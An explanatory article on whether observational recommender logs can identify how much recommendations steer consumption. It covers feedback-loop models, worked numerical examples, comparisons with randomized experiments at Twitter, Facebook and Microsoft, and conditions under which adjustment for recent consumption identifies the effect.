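# Feedback loops between recommender systems and users: what observational logs can and cannot reveal about steering

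## How recommendation logs arise and why they confound

A recommender system is software that selects which items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Video sites, music services, shops and news feeds all use one. The selection depends largely on the user's past behaviour. YouTube, for instance, says that its homepage relies primarily on watch history and also uses searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys. The videos the user then watches are added to that history, so one week's recommendations help shape the next week's. Krauth, Wang and Jordan, in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, divide this cycle into three repeating steps: the system makes recommendations, collects users' responses, and retrains on them.

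Recommender services log what they show each user and what the user then consumes. Regulators, researchers and the companies themselves would like to use these logs to learn how much recommendations change what people consume. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gives the example of whether recommendations increase the viewing of inflammatory material. Such effects are hard to measure from logs because recommenders mostly show people things they already tend to like. When someone sees a bread video on the homepage and watches it, the log contains the same two entries whether the recommendation caused them to watch it or they would have watched it anyway.

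### One user over three weeks

Marta, a hypothetical user of a video service, receives a bread oven as a present. In the first week she searches for baking videos and watches several hours of them. The service hasn't recommended any, so her interest came from outside it. Because these videos are now in her history, the recommender gives part of her homepage to baking. In the second week the novelty of the oven is wearing off, but she still watches a fair number of baking videos, some through searches and some through the homepage. The third week's homepage depends on both that viewing and the second week's recommendations, because this recommender changes its output gradually to avoid overreacting to a single week. By the third week, Marta's homepage shows more baking videos than it did in the first week, but she spends less time watching them.

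The log cannot show how much of that third week's viewing the recommendations caused, because it doesn't record what she would have watched if the service had never recommended baking. She would still have watched some, since she owned the oven and had got into the habit.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found evidence of this kind of loop in a randomized field experiment on a large short-video platform. The experiment tested a campaign of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep. For a randomly assigned group of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost. Random assignment makes this persistence hard to dispute. Luo and colleagues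 argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity material, learned from their responses to the clips, and then showed them more of it. The evidence for this explanation is less direct, since it comes from changes in the mix of content in users' feeds and from differences between users.

Past recommendations have already shaped any log that a researcher reads. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) described how each new model learns from data that an earlier model's recommendations have confounded. It also argued that repeating this loop makes users' behaviour more alike.

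### What a log contains

Real logs contain much more than a list of titles. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) released a month of records from the Chinese app Kuaishou, covering 27,285 users and some 322 million ordinary recommendations. The records include the user, the video, the time and twelve kinds of response, among them clicks, likes and viewing time. For part of the month, the app also inserted randomly chosen videos into people's feeds, but the probability of insertion remains a commercial secret. *When Category Means Move* (2026), an audit of these data, notes that they also omit the video's position in the list and the identity of the video that a random one replaced.

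*Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) presents a log of 4.79 billion events from the music service Yandex.Music. Each listening event includes the user, the track, the time, the share of the track played, and a flag showing whether the listen came through a recommendation or was "organic", meaning the user found the track independently. The log omits tracks that the service offered and the user ignored.

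The flag marks 48.74% of all listens as recommendation-driven, but it records only how a listener reached a track, and she might have played it anyway. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026), a study of recommendations in the Spotify app, uses the term "sure thing" for a user who will stream an item with or without the recommendation. When a sure thing clicks on the recommendation, the flag marks the listen as recommendation-driven even though the recommendation added nothing. The flag can also miss a recommendation's influence. If someone first hears a band through a recommendation and searches for it a month later, the flag marks that listen as organic even though the recommendation led to it.

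Most logs also omit the probability that the recommender would show the item it showed. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) explain in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that calculating this probability takes a lot of computation when the catalogue is large, and that many systems draw an item from a distribution without ever working out its probability. A recommender that seldom shows a kind of video collects little evidence of whether users want it, so if a user doesn't watch it, the reason may be their taste or only that the feed rarely offers it. Logs also omit circumstances outside the platform, such as Marta's oven.

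### The loop as a causal graph

Let $x_t$ stand for a user's consumption in week $t$ and $u_t$ for the platform action, meaning what the recommender shows the user after processing that week's consumption. In the video example that Cheng and colleagues use, $x_t$ holds the hours streamed in each category, together with other facts that affect later weeks, such as revenue per category, and $u_t$ measures how many videos from each category the service recommends. They write the exchange as two equations. The first gives the user's consumption in week $t$:

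$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t$$

The second gives the recommender's answer to it:

$$u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1})$$

The function $f$ describes how much interest carries over from one week to the next. The function $g$ describes how much the recommendations add, which is what an auditor wants to know. The term $\xi_t$ is a consumption shock, a change in consumption caused by neither past consumption nor the platform. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the first version of the paper, give the example of a rise in Bitcoin's price that sends many users to cryptocurrency videos. In the second equation, $h$ is the recommender's response to consumption, and $r$ is platform memory, the part of today's recommendations that depends on earlier ones.

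In a graph of this process, each variable is a point and each direct influence is an arrow. Arrows run into $x_t$ from $x_{t-1}$, $u_{t-1}$ and the shock, and into $u_t$ from $x_t$ and $u_{t-1}$. The process is a loop, but the graph contains no cycle because no arrow leads back to an earlier point in the sequence. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) lay out loops over time in the same way for HIV patients, whose blood counts guide their treatment, which then changes their later blood counts. Pearl explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that a missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because an arrow only allows for an influence of unknown size, while a missing arrow means there is no direct influence. This graph therefore assumes that nothing in week 1 directly influences week 3, and that nothing outside the log directly influences both the recommendations and later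 consumption.

Putting numbers into the equations gives a small running system:

$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.2\,u_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

$$u_t = 0.8\,x_t + 0.5\,u_{t-1}$$

Both quantities start from zero, and the shocks are independent of one another with mean zero and variance 1. Zero means an ordinary level, so a negative value is simply less than usual. Half of any unusual interest survives into the following week, and each extra unit of recommendation adds 0.2 units of consumption. Marta's oven can be a shock of 1 in the first week, with no shocks afterwards:

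| Week | Carried over from last week's viewing | Added by recommendations | Shock | Consumption $x$ | Action $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

Only the last two columns are in the log. Without recommendations, Marta's viewing would have halved each week, to 0.5 and then 0.25, so recommendations account for slightly more than half of her week 3 figure. The table's recommendations column shows only 0.19 for that week because some of the interest "carried over" from week 2 came from the recommendations after week 1.

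An analysis therefore has to account for past actions and past consumption together. One extra unit of $u_1$ raises $x_3$ by a total of 0.232 through three paths. It increases second-week viewing, half of which carries over to $x_3$ (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). It also raises $u_2$ through platform memory, which in turn raises $x_3$ (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10). Finally, the additional second-week viewing prompts more recommendations, which raise $x_3$ further (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032). Second-week viewing is thus both a result of earlier recommendations and a cause of later ones, a pattern that Hernán and Robins call treatment-confounder feedback.

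### Why the plain slope misleads

The steering effect is the change in average consumption caused by setting the platform action to one value rather than another. "Setting" has an exact meaning here. In Pearl's notation, $do(u_2 = 1)$ stands for an altered model: strike out the equation that normally produces $u_2$, write $u_2 = 1$ in its place, and leave all the other equations alone. The effect on the very next period, the one-step effect, is then

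$$S(u,u') = E[x_t \mid do(u_{t-1}=u')] - E[x_t \mid do(u_{t-1}=u)].$$

Cheng and colleagues called this quantity the "steerability of consumption" in 2023 and the "performative effect" in 2024. In the running system it equals $0.2\,(u'-u)$, or 0.2 per unit of recommendation.

Now give an analyst the logs of a very large number of users, each with shocks of their own, and let the analyst fit a straight line that predicts $x_3$ from $u_2$. The slope comes out at about 0.67, more than three times the true effect. Substituting the equations into one another shows why:

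$$u_2 = 0.928\,\xi_1 + 0.8\,\xi_2$$

$$x_3 = 0.516\,\xi_1 + 0.66\,\xi_2 + \xi_3$$

The shocks of the first two weeks appear in both lines. A fitted slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the predictor, here 1.006 / 1.501 = 0.67. Users with one more unit of $u_2$ had, on average, 0.94 units more viewing in week 2, because the recommender responds to viewing. Half of that extra viewing carries over into week 3 whatever the platform shows, which contributes 0.47 to the slope. The real effect of $u_2$ contributes the other 0.2.

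The 0.47 comes from confounding because the recommendation and the later viewing share a cause, $x_2$, and would move together even if neither influenced the other. Athey and colleagues give an example from chatbots. If people with homework questions get more factual answers and are also more engaged users, the data will link facts to engagement, although adding facts to an answer about someone's relationship may not affect engagement.

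Changing one number at a time in the running system shows how badly the slope can mislead. If the true effect is zero instead of 0.2, so that recommendations do nothing, the slope is still 0.47. If the effect stays at 0.2 but the recommender turns away from whatever a user has just watched, with −0.8 in place of 0.8, the slope is about −0.27. An analyst who took that slope at face value would conclude that recommending a subject puts people off it. A larger sample would not help in either case, because these are the slopes in an infinitely large log.

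### When a log can settle the effect

The usual remedy is adjustment for the common cause: compare users who are alike in it, then average those comparisons over the whole population. For the running system the formula is

$$E[x_3 \mid do(u_2=u)] = \int E[x_3 \mid u_2=u,\, x_2=z]\;p(z)\,dz,$$

where $p(z)$ is the distribution of second-week viewing among all users. Take only the users who watched exactly one unit more than usual in week 2, and the slope of $x_3$ on $u_2$ among them is 0.2. Second-week viewing is enough by itself because every route that links $u_2$ to $x_3$, apart from the direct arrow, runs through it. First-week recommendations, for example, affect both $u_2$ and $x_3$, but they reach $x_3$ only by way of $x_2$ or of $u_2$ itself. Cheng and colleagues prove the same for their general equations.

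Adjustment requires overlap, which means that users with the same relevant history are sometimes shown different things. Formally, every action must have a positive probability at every value of the common cause that occurs. If everyone who watched six hours of baking got exactly twenty baking recommendations, nobody could learn from the log what effect ten would have had. Whether overlap holds depends on how much history counts as relevant. Under a fixed rule, the complete history leaves only one possible action, so there is no overlap among users who share it.

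Under Pearl's definition, a steering effect is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and generate the same distribution of logged data also agree on the effect. Suppose that the shocks are normally distributed and the log is missing its column for $x_2$. A second model, in which consumption in week 3 is 0.67 times $u_2$ plus independent noise of variance 1.03, would then generate the same joint distribution of $u_2$ and $x_3$ as the running system. The effect is 0.67 in the second model and 0.2 in the running system, and data from more users could not distinguish them. If the log includes $x_2$, the models can be distinguished, because second-week viewing still helps to predict $x_3$ once $u_2$ is known in the running system but not in the second model.

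All of this depends on the Markov assumption, that the last period's consumption and action contain everything from the past that affects the next period. (Pearl uses "Markovian" differently, for a graph without cycles whose error terms are independent.) Under this assumption, Marta's first week affects her third only through what she watched and was shown in between. Someone who bakes every December violates it, because the November log contains no sign of the coming interest. Cheng and colleagues defend the assumption for platforms by arguing that companies retrain their models daily or even hourly on fresh data, so recommendations depend mainly on the recent past. They concede that users' habits and interests last, and propose including them in the state, for instance as the share of a person's clicks that each category has received over a long period. That works for habits that have left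 a trace in the log, but not for a hidden state, such as a mood or an interest that has not yet shown up in clicks.

Researchers have approached the problem in four ways. Some run experiments that randomize what users see. Cheng and colleagues model behaviour over time and use consumption shocks as their source of variation. Athey and colleagues propose that platforms record the randomness already present in their recommenders. Others collect their own measurements from outside the platform. The four groups disagree about whether the log contains everything that drives later choices, and about whether a short-run effect shows lasting steering.

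## The case for relying on randomized experiments

In the running system, platform memory means that users who watched the same amount in week 2 still got different recommendations. Because of these differences, adjusting for second-week viewing recovers the true effect. Without them, the log is not enough to determine the effect.

Suppose the recommender follows the fixed rule $u_t = 0.8\,x_t$. Write $a$ for persistence, the share of one week's viewing that carries over to the next, and $b$ for the one-step effect. Putting the rule into the consumption equation gives

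$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + b\,u_{t-1} + \xi_t = (a + 0.8\,b)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

The log reveals the sum $a + 0.8b$ and nothing more about either number. Very different systems can share the same sum:

| Persistence $a$ | One-step effect $b$ | Viewing next week per extra unit this week, as logged | The same, if recommendations stayed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
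| 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

After Marta's oven arrives, all three systems record viewing of 1, 0.66 and 0.44 and recommendations of 0.80, 0.53 and 0.35 over three weeks. The recommender has no influence on her if $b$ is 0, but accounts for about 60% of her second-week viewing if $b$ is 0.5. That difference would matter a great deal to a regulator, but the effect is not identifiable from the logs because all three have the same distribution in every column and every week.

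Data from earlier weeks don't help either, because this week's viewing already determines this week's recommendations. An analyst could assume a value for persistence and solve for $b$, but the assumed value would determine the answer.

Random assignment solves the problem. Suppose that in week 2 the platform tosses a coin for each user, adding one unit of recommendation for heads and removing one for tails. If $e$ is +1 or −1 according to the toss, then

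$$x_3 = (a + 0.8\,b)\,x_2 + b\,e + \xi_3.$$

The coin is independent of $x_2$ and the shock, so those terms have the same average in both groups. The groups' average viewing in week 3 therefore differs by $2b$, which is 0, 0.4 or 1 in the three systems. With 1,000 users in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06, small enough to distinguish the three systems easily. The analyst doesn't need to know the users' histories or the recommender's rule. The sleep-reminder experiment relied on the same logic.

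### Why adding more history can make things worse

A fixed rule is an extreme case, but adding detail to an analysis moves it closer to that case. An analyst who worries about a hidden common cause will usually adjust for more of each user's history, such as further weeks, categories and clicks. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines the drawback of doing this. Each added variable makes a hidden common cause less likely, but also makes what each user received easier to predict. Overlap fails when that prediction becomes certain.

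Many modern estimators need strict overlap, which requires every user's chance of receiving the treatment to lie between some fixed number $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.1, no method that uses the adjustment variables can predict who received the treatment with more than 90% accuracy. Strict overlap fails when a recommender follows a fixed rule and the analyst adjusts for all of its inputs.

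D'Amour and colleagues also prove that strict overlap forces the treated and untreated groups to resemble each other more closely as the number of variables $p$ grows. For two groups of equal size, with $\eta = 0.1$ and uncorrelated variables of variance 1 within each group, their bound becomes

$$\text{average difference in means} \;\le\; \frac{2.67}{\sqrt{p}}.$$

The groups can differ by at most 0.84 standard deviations on the average variable when there are ten variables, and by at most 0.08 when there are 1,000. Personalization works against such similarity, since a recommender shows baking videos to some people because their records differ from other people's. The bound is looser when the variables are strongly correlated, as those in viewing records often are. Overlap is also easier to achieve if the platform's choice depends only on a short summary of the history, but the analyst then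 has to know what belongs in the summary.

Adjusting for a longer history also takes much more data. Cheng and colleagues estimate that if $n$ records are enough to adjust for one past period, about $n^K$ are needed for $K$ periods. A problem that takes 1,000 records with one week of history would then take about a billion with three weeks. They saw the effect in a simulated recommender that offered one user items from four topics over 751 steps. Every comparison they needed had some data when the history included one or two past ratings, but with three ratings, 4 of the 27 comparisons had none, even when the recommender chose items at random.

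Even platforms, which have the fullest records, can leave important variables out of their models. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers often simplify a model's inputs or split a system into modules. A model can then lack facts that another part of the system used to choose the recommendations, which reintroduces confounding even though the platform recorded those facts.

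### Twitter's settings

Researchers can check how much these problems matter when they have both an experiment and observational data on the same feature. In a within-study comparison, they estimate the feature's effect from the observational data and check whether it matches the experimental estimate.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, made four such comparisons on Twitter, each with millions of users. Three concerned personalization: push notifications chosen by an algorithm, emails chosen the same way, and the algorithmic timeline. The outcome was minutes spent on Twitter for the first two and minutes spent on the timeline for the third. The fourth concerned a filter that hid notifications a model judged low-quality, and the outcome was how often users blocked strangers who mentioned them.

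In each experiment, a randomly chosen control group never received the feature. The treatment group received it by default but could switch it off, and between 1% and 10% of its members did. The benchmark was the average effect on people who kept the feature. Milli and colleagues calculated it by taking the difference in average outcome between the whole treatment group and the control group, and dividing by the share of the treatment group who kept the feature. If 5% switched it off and the group averages differed by 1.9 minutes, the effect would be 1.9 / 0.95 = 2 minutes. This assumes that the feature had no lasting effect on people who switched it off.

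They then ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature with people who switched it off, which is all that an analyst without an experiment could do. They tried four estimators:

- the plain difference in average outcomes;
- exact matching on three yes-or-no facts about the account, such as whether it had a profile picture;
- a regression that used twelve characteristics to predict what people who kept the feature would have done without it;
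- weighting, which made the people who switched it off resemble the others on the same twelve characteristics.

All four observational methods performed badly in all four cases. The experiments showed that personalized notifications, emails and timelines increased the time people spent, but every observational estimate showed a decrease. For the quality filter, the estimates correctly showed a reduction in blocking but overstated it by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

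The usual diagnostic showed little sign of a problem, since the two groups were acceptably balanced on almost all twelve characteristics after weighting. Milli and colleagues suggest that people who switch features off may be heavy users who know the settings well, or people who enjoy Twitter more without personalization. In either case, they would spend more time on the site for reasons the twelve characteristics did not capture.

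A critic could reply that the characteristics were weak because they included the age of the account and its lifetime number of tweets, but not how much time the person had recently spent on Twitter. Milli and colleagues explain that they could not measure activity just before the choice because people who never switched a feature off have no switching date to count back from.

Adjusting for detailed records of past behaviour can remove most of the bias from an observational estimate. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied how Facebook users influence one another to share information and media. The unadjusted estimate overstated the effect by 320%, and adjusting for demographic variables barely improved it. Adjusting for earlier behaviour closely related to the outcome removed 91% of the bias. A model with more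 than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%, and its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from that of a large experiment. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that ordinary platform data can never replace an experiment.

### Advertising on Facebook

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) compared observational estimates of the effects of Facebook ads with the results of 15 experiments, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. When the advertiser's ad won the auction to be shown to someone in the control group, Facebook showed that person the runner-up's ad instead. Despite the rich data, the observational estimates of the increase in purchases were wrong by a factor of three in half of the studies.

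Gordon and colleagues identify three sources of this confounding. People who are more active online see more ads and buy more. The ad system favours users it predicts will buy. Competing advertisers' bids also affect which users an advertiser reaches. The researchers calculated how informative a missing variable would have to be to explain the error. For some campaigns, it would have to be more informative than all the recorded variables combined.

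A much larger follow-up, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), covered 663 experiments and more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. These included Facebook's own prediction of whether the user would respond to the ad, which is a major factor in deciding who sees it. The researchers tried matching and also double machine learning, a method that combines a model of who sees the ad with a model of who responds. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which ads increased an outcome among people who saw them:

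| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning usually improved on a raw comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad, but in about three quarters of cases its estimate still differed significantly from the experiment's. Gordon and colleagues attribute the gap more to the data than to the models. To reconstruct who saw an ad, Facebook would have to keep the information behind each auction: whether the ad took part, whether it won, and whether it then appeared on the user's screen. They estimate that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and doubt that a company could justify the cost of storing all this.

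### A recent comparison in Windows

The newest of these comparisons shows that the same data can give an accurate estimate for one outcome but not for another. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a Windows feature for a random set of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) compared the two groups' results on two measures of computer performance.

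For a general performance measure, all five adjustment methods produced confidence intervals that included the experimental result. This required removing the 32% of computers whose characteristics made adoption too easy to predict, and tuning the models to the data. With badly tuned models, the estimate was no better than a raw comparison. For the outcome that the feature was meant to change, even the best estimates showed a 54% fall in probability, when the true fall was 43%.

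Without the experiment, a researcher would have had trouble telling the good estimate from the bad one. The bad estimate easily passed a common sensitivity check, which tests whether a plausible hidden variable could reduce the effect to zero. Young and Dillon found a better clue, which was that their recorded variables explained almost none of the variation in that outcome. An analyst could take this as a sign that something may be missing, but could not use it to calculate the correct estimate.

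### How far the evidence applies to recommenders

These comparisons do not directly test a recommender whose output depends on past viewing. On Twitter and in Windows, users chose a setting for their own reasons, which might never appear in a log. A recommender selects items using inputs that the platform holds, so the platform could in principle record all of them. The Twitter estimates that had the wrong sign are therefore a poor guide to how large the errors would be for recommendations.

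Facebook's ad system is closer to a recommender because its predictions and auctions largely determined who saw an ad. The researchers recorded most user characteristics on the Sunday before a campaign began, but the ad system kept updating its predictions during the campaign. Their results show the confounding that can occur when a log omits some of the system's inputs. Logging every input would remove this confounding, but if the system followed a fixed rule, users with the same inputs would all get the same treatment, leaving no overlap to compare. The Facebook studies provide evidence of the confounding, while the evidence for the lack of overlap is mathematical. Neither study tested a method that follows the same users' consumption and recommendations from week to week.

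*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used Netflix's logs to estimate how much each row of titles on the homepage added to engagement. It compared the estimates with 11 A/B tests that removed rows for some users, and found an $R^2$ of 0.82. The agreement is close, but an $R^2$ from a fitted line would be just as high if every estimate were twice the true effect. The logs were also unusual because Netflix deliberately randomizes some of its selections and records the probability of each one. The result therefore supports randomizing selections and recording their probabilities, but it provides little evidence about logs without that randomness.

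### Objections to experiments

Consent is the most serious ethical objection. Platforms often experiment on people who do not know they are taking part. Milli and colleagues trace much of the criticism to a Facebook study that altered people's news feeds to see whether more positive or negative posts would affect their moods. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a more recent experiment on 1% of the users of TipTop, a social media platform, who had agreed to such tests only by accepting its terms and conditions. The paper defends this on the grounds that informed consent can make the results less representative, because people who know about an experiment may behave differently, and those who agree to join may differ from those who refuse.

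Milli and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in studying people who choose their own settings, an approach that seems to avoid the ethical problem of experiments. One reason to give users control is that nobody has an adequate model of what they want. But to estimate effects from their choices, a researcher has to account for everything that influences both the choice and the outcome, which requires such a model. These results give reason to doubt that such studies can replace experiments, but they do not make experiments without consent acceptable. One argument for those experiments is that platforms already change feeds for everyone without asking, and randomizing a change at least lets researchers measure its effect. This argument is strongest for changes the platform would have made anyway, and much weaker for an experiment designed to expose people to something harmful.

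Experiments also cost money, and a platform may lose revenue by withholding a profitable feature. The cost varies widely. Gordon and colleagues report that Facebook lost little by showing the control group the ad that came second in the auction, because so many advertisers were competing.

Platforms can also use some experiments to predict the results of others. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a model on 2,226 ad experiments at Meta. For campaigns outside its training data, the model's predictions of extra purchases and other responses per dollar had an $R^2$ of 0.88, compared with 0.19 for the industry practice of crediting the last ad a customer clicked. The method still requires many experiments, since training on only 50 gave an $R^2$ of 0.37. It also requires new ones, because accuracy fell by 21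 percentage points when the model predicted results for a year missing from its training data.

Randomized experiments can still give wrong answers to some questions about a recommender. When a platform tests two algorithms side by side, each may learn from data that the other generated. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) discusses the resulting error, called "symbiosis bias", which an earlier field experiment detected on a large recommender. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a related problem with small trials, in which a new algorithm may not gather enough data to work well and creators have little reason to adapt to it. The trial can then understate how well the algorithm would perform if everyone used it. These problems mainly affect comparisons between whole algorithms. The coin toss in the running system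 only measures how one user responds to a few more or fewer recommendations, and shared training data affects that measurement much less.

The hardest objection to answer is that most people who want to know the effect cannot run the experiment. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that tests run by platforms concentrate the ability to experiment inside the companies. Outsiders can use alternatives such as the custom feeds on the social network Bluesky that *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes, but these do not let them change YouTube's or TikTok's recommender. Many therefore fall back on observational comparisons. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026), for example, matches people who began using an algorithmic feed with similar people who never did, and compares how their writing changed. This improves on the Twitter comparisons by following each person from a baseline, but the users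 still chose the feed themselves. A regulator could order a platform to run an experiment, but would depend on the company to carry it out properly and report the results in full.

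## The case that behaviour over time makes logs sufficient

Cheng and colleagues worked out conditions under which a log is enough even if the recommender makes no random choices and nobody runs an experiment. People's interests change for reasons unrelated to the platform, and a recommender with memory keeps reacting to a change after the interest has faded. Two people who watch the same amount this week can therefore get different recommendations. If such people differ in no other way, any average difference in what they watch next week comes from the recommendations.

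### The model and its assumptions

The model is the pair of equations from the first section:

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1}).$$

In general, $x_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers and $u_t$ a list of $p$ numbers, such as the videos recommended in each of $p$ categories. The second equation has no noise term, so the model covers platforms that compute their recommendations from past data without any randomness, where overlap is hardest to defend. It makes five assumptions:

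| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Markov dynamics | Nothing older than the previous week affects consumption directly, and the recommender uses only this week's consumption and its own previous action |
| Additive, unchanging rules | Past consumption and past recommendations make separate contributions that add up, and $f$, $g$, $h$ and $r$ stay the same from week to week |
| Independent shocks | Shocks in different weeks are unrelated to one another and to the user's starting point |
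| Full-support shocks | In the weeks that matter, every possible value of the shock has positive probability density |
| Responsive platform | Earlier consumption can push the remembered part of the recommendations to any value |

Responsiveness has an exact definition. Let $y$ be consumption in an earlier week and $c$ the amount that platform memory added to that week's action. The action was then $h(y) + c$, and the part of it that survives into the following week's action is

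$$q_c(y) = r(h(y) + c).$$

A platform is responsive if, for every $c$, this function is continuously differentiable, takes every possible value as $y$ varies, and has a Jacobian of full rank. The Jacobian is the grid of slopes relating each kind of recommendation to each measure of consumption. Full rank rules out, for example, a recommender that always raises baking and gardening videos in the same proportion, because no change in viewing could then change the amount of one without the other. Cheng and colleagues compare the condition to a form of monotonicity where more views in a category bring more recommendations from it.

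With normally distributed shocks, the running system meets all five conditions. Its $q_c(y)$ is $0.5\,(0.8y + c) = 0.4y + 0.5c$, which has a slope of 0.4 and takes every real value. Under the fixed rule, $r$ is zero, so nothing carries over to the next week and the platform isn't responsive.

### Why the latest consumption is enough

Suppose an auditor wants to know how week 2's recommendations affect week 3's viewing. If the platform set $u_2$ to some value $u$ for everyone, average viewing in week 3 would be

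$$E[x_3 \mid do(u_2 = u)] = E[f(x_2)] + g(u) + E[\xi_3].$$

The week 3 shock is independent of everything before it, so the average among users in the log who watched $z$ in week 2 and were shown $u$ is $f(z) + g(u) + E[\xi_3]$. Averaging this over all users' week 2 viewing gives the line above. The adjustment formula is therefore valid with $x_2$ alone, and the steering effect is $g(u') - g(u)$.

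Cheng and colleagues show in an appendix that this step works without full independence, as long as the average week 3 shock is the same whatever a user watched and saw in week 2.

Adjusting for week 1's viewing as well would make the analysis impossible in the running system. Since $u_2 = 0.8\,x_2 + 0.4\,x_1$, people who match on both weeks' viewing all got the same recommendations, so the analyst would have no differing recommendations to compare. The Markov assumption allows the analyst to leave $x_1$ out.

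### Why one shock is not enough

Adjustment still requires people with the same week 2 viewing to have received different recommendations. Suppose everyone is identical through week 1, with $x_1 = u_1 = 0$, and the only shock before week 3 comes in week 2. Then $x_2 = \xi_2$ and $u_2 = 0.8\,x_2$. Users differ in how much they watch, but their viewing determines their recommendations, just as under the fixed rule.

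To prove that this defeats any method, Cheng and colleagues build a second system that produces the same log. Take any function $\Delta$ of the action that is not zero everywhere, and define

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + \Delta(h(x)), \qquad \hat g(u) = g(u) - \Delta(u).$$

The new system adds $\Delta$ to persistence and subtracts it from the effect of recommendations. Every action in the log equals $h(x)$, so the two changes cancel and the data look the same. In the running system, $\Delta(u) = 0.2u$ gives persistence of 0.66 and no steering effect, while $\Delta(u) = -0.3u$ gives persistence of 0.26 and an effect of 0.5. These are the rival systems that data from the fixed rule could not distinguish.

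### How an older shock restores overlap

Now let shocks occur in both week 1 and week 2. Subtracting the recommender's response to current viewing from its week 2 action leaves

$$u_2 - 0.8\,x_2 = 0.5\,u_1 = 0.4\,x_1.$$

The remainder is platform memory, which depends on week 1's viewing. That viewing came entirely from the week 1 shock, so platform memory can differ between people with the same week 2 viewing.

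Compare Marta, whose oven gave her a shock of 1 in week 1, with Tom, who watched nothing unusual in week 1 but had a shock of 0.66 in week 2, perhaps because a friend invited him to a baking contest:

| User | Viewing, week 1 | Viewing, week 2 | Recommendations, week 2 | Expected viewing, week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Tom | 0 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Marta gets 0.40 more units of recommendation than Tom because the recommender still reflects her earlier enthusiasm. Her expected viewing in week 3 is 0.08 higher than Tom's, and 0.08 / 0.40 gives 0.2, the true steering effect. One pair of users would not be enough to show this, since individual shocks also affect each user's viewing in week 3, but those shocks average out over many such pairs.

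Cheng and colleagues' general proof follows the same path. Whatever the week 1 shock was, the week 2 shock can still bring $x_2$ to any value. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$p(\xi_1 = a \mid x_2 = b) = \frac{p(x_2 = b \mid \xi_1 = a)\; p(\xi_1 = a)}{p(x_2 = b)}.$$

Everything on the right is positive, so every week 1 shock remains possible among people with the same week 2 viewing. A responsive platform maps these shocks onto every possible value of the remembered part of the action. Adding $h(x_2)$, which is the same for all of them, only shifts those values by a constant. Every action is therefore possible at every level of week 2 viewing, which is the overlap that adjustment requires.

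The argument depends on both shocks, because the older one makes recommendations differ and the newer one lets people with different pasts reach the same current state.

The log has to record only $x_2$, $u_2$ and $x_3$, because the week 1 shock has already affected $u_2$. The auditor doesn't have to observe that shock, or even week 1's viewing.

This source of variation can be small. With shocks of variance 1, holding week 2 viewing fixed removes about 93% of the variance in the running system's recommendations. The remaining 7% is enough to estimate the effect in a large log. If platform memory were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the effect would still be identifiable, but the remaining differences would be a tenth as large, and an analyst would need about a hundred times as many users for the same precision.

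### What Theorem 1 establishes

Cheng and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes a responsive platform, independent shocks, and a log of $x_{T-1}$, $u_{T-1}$ and $x_T$ for many users. Its positive half, just described, is that the steering effect is identifiable for every pair of actions if full-support shocks occur in each of the two weeks before $T$.

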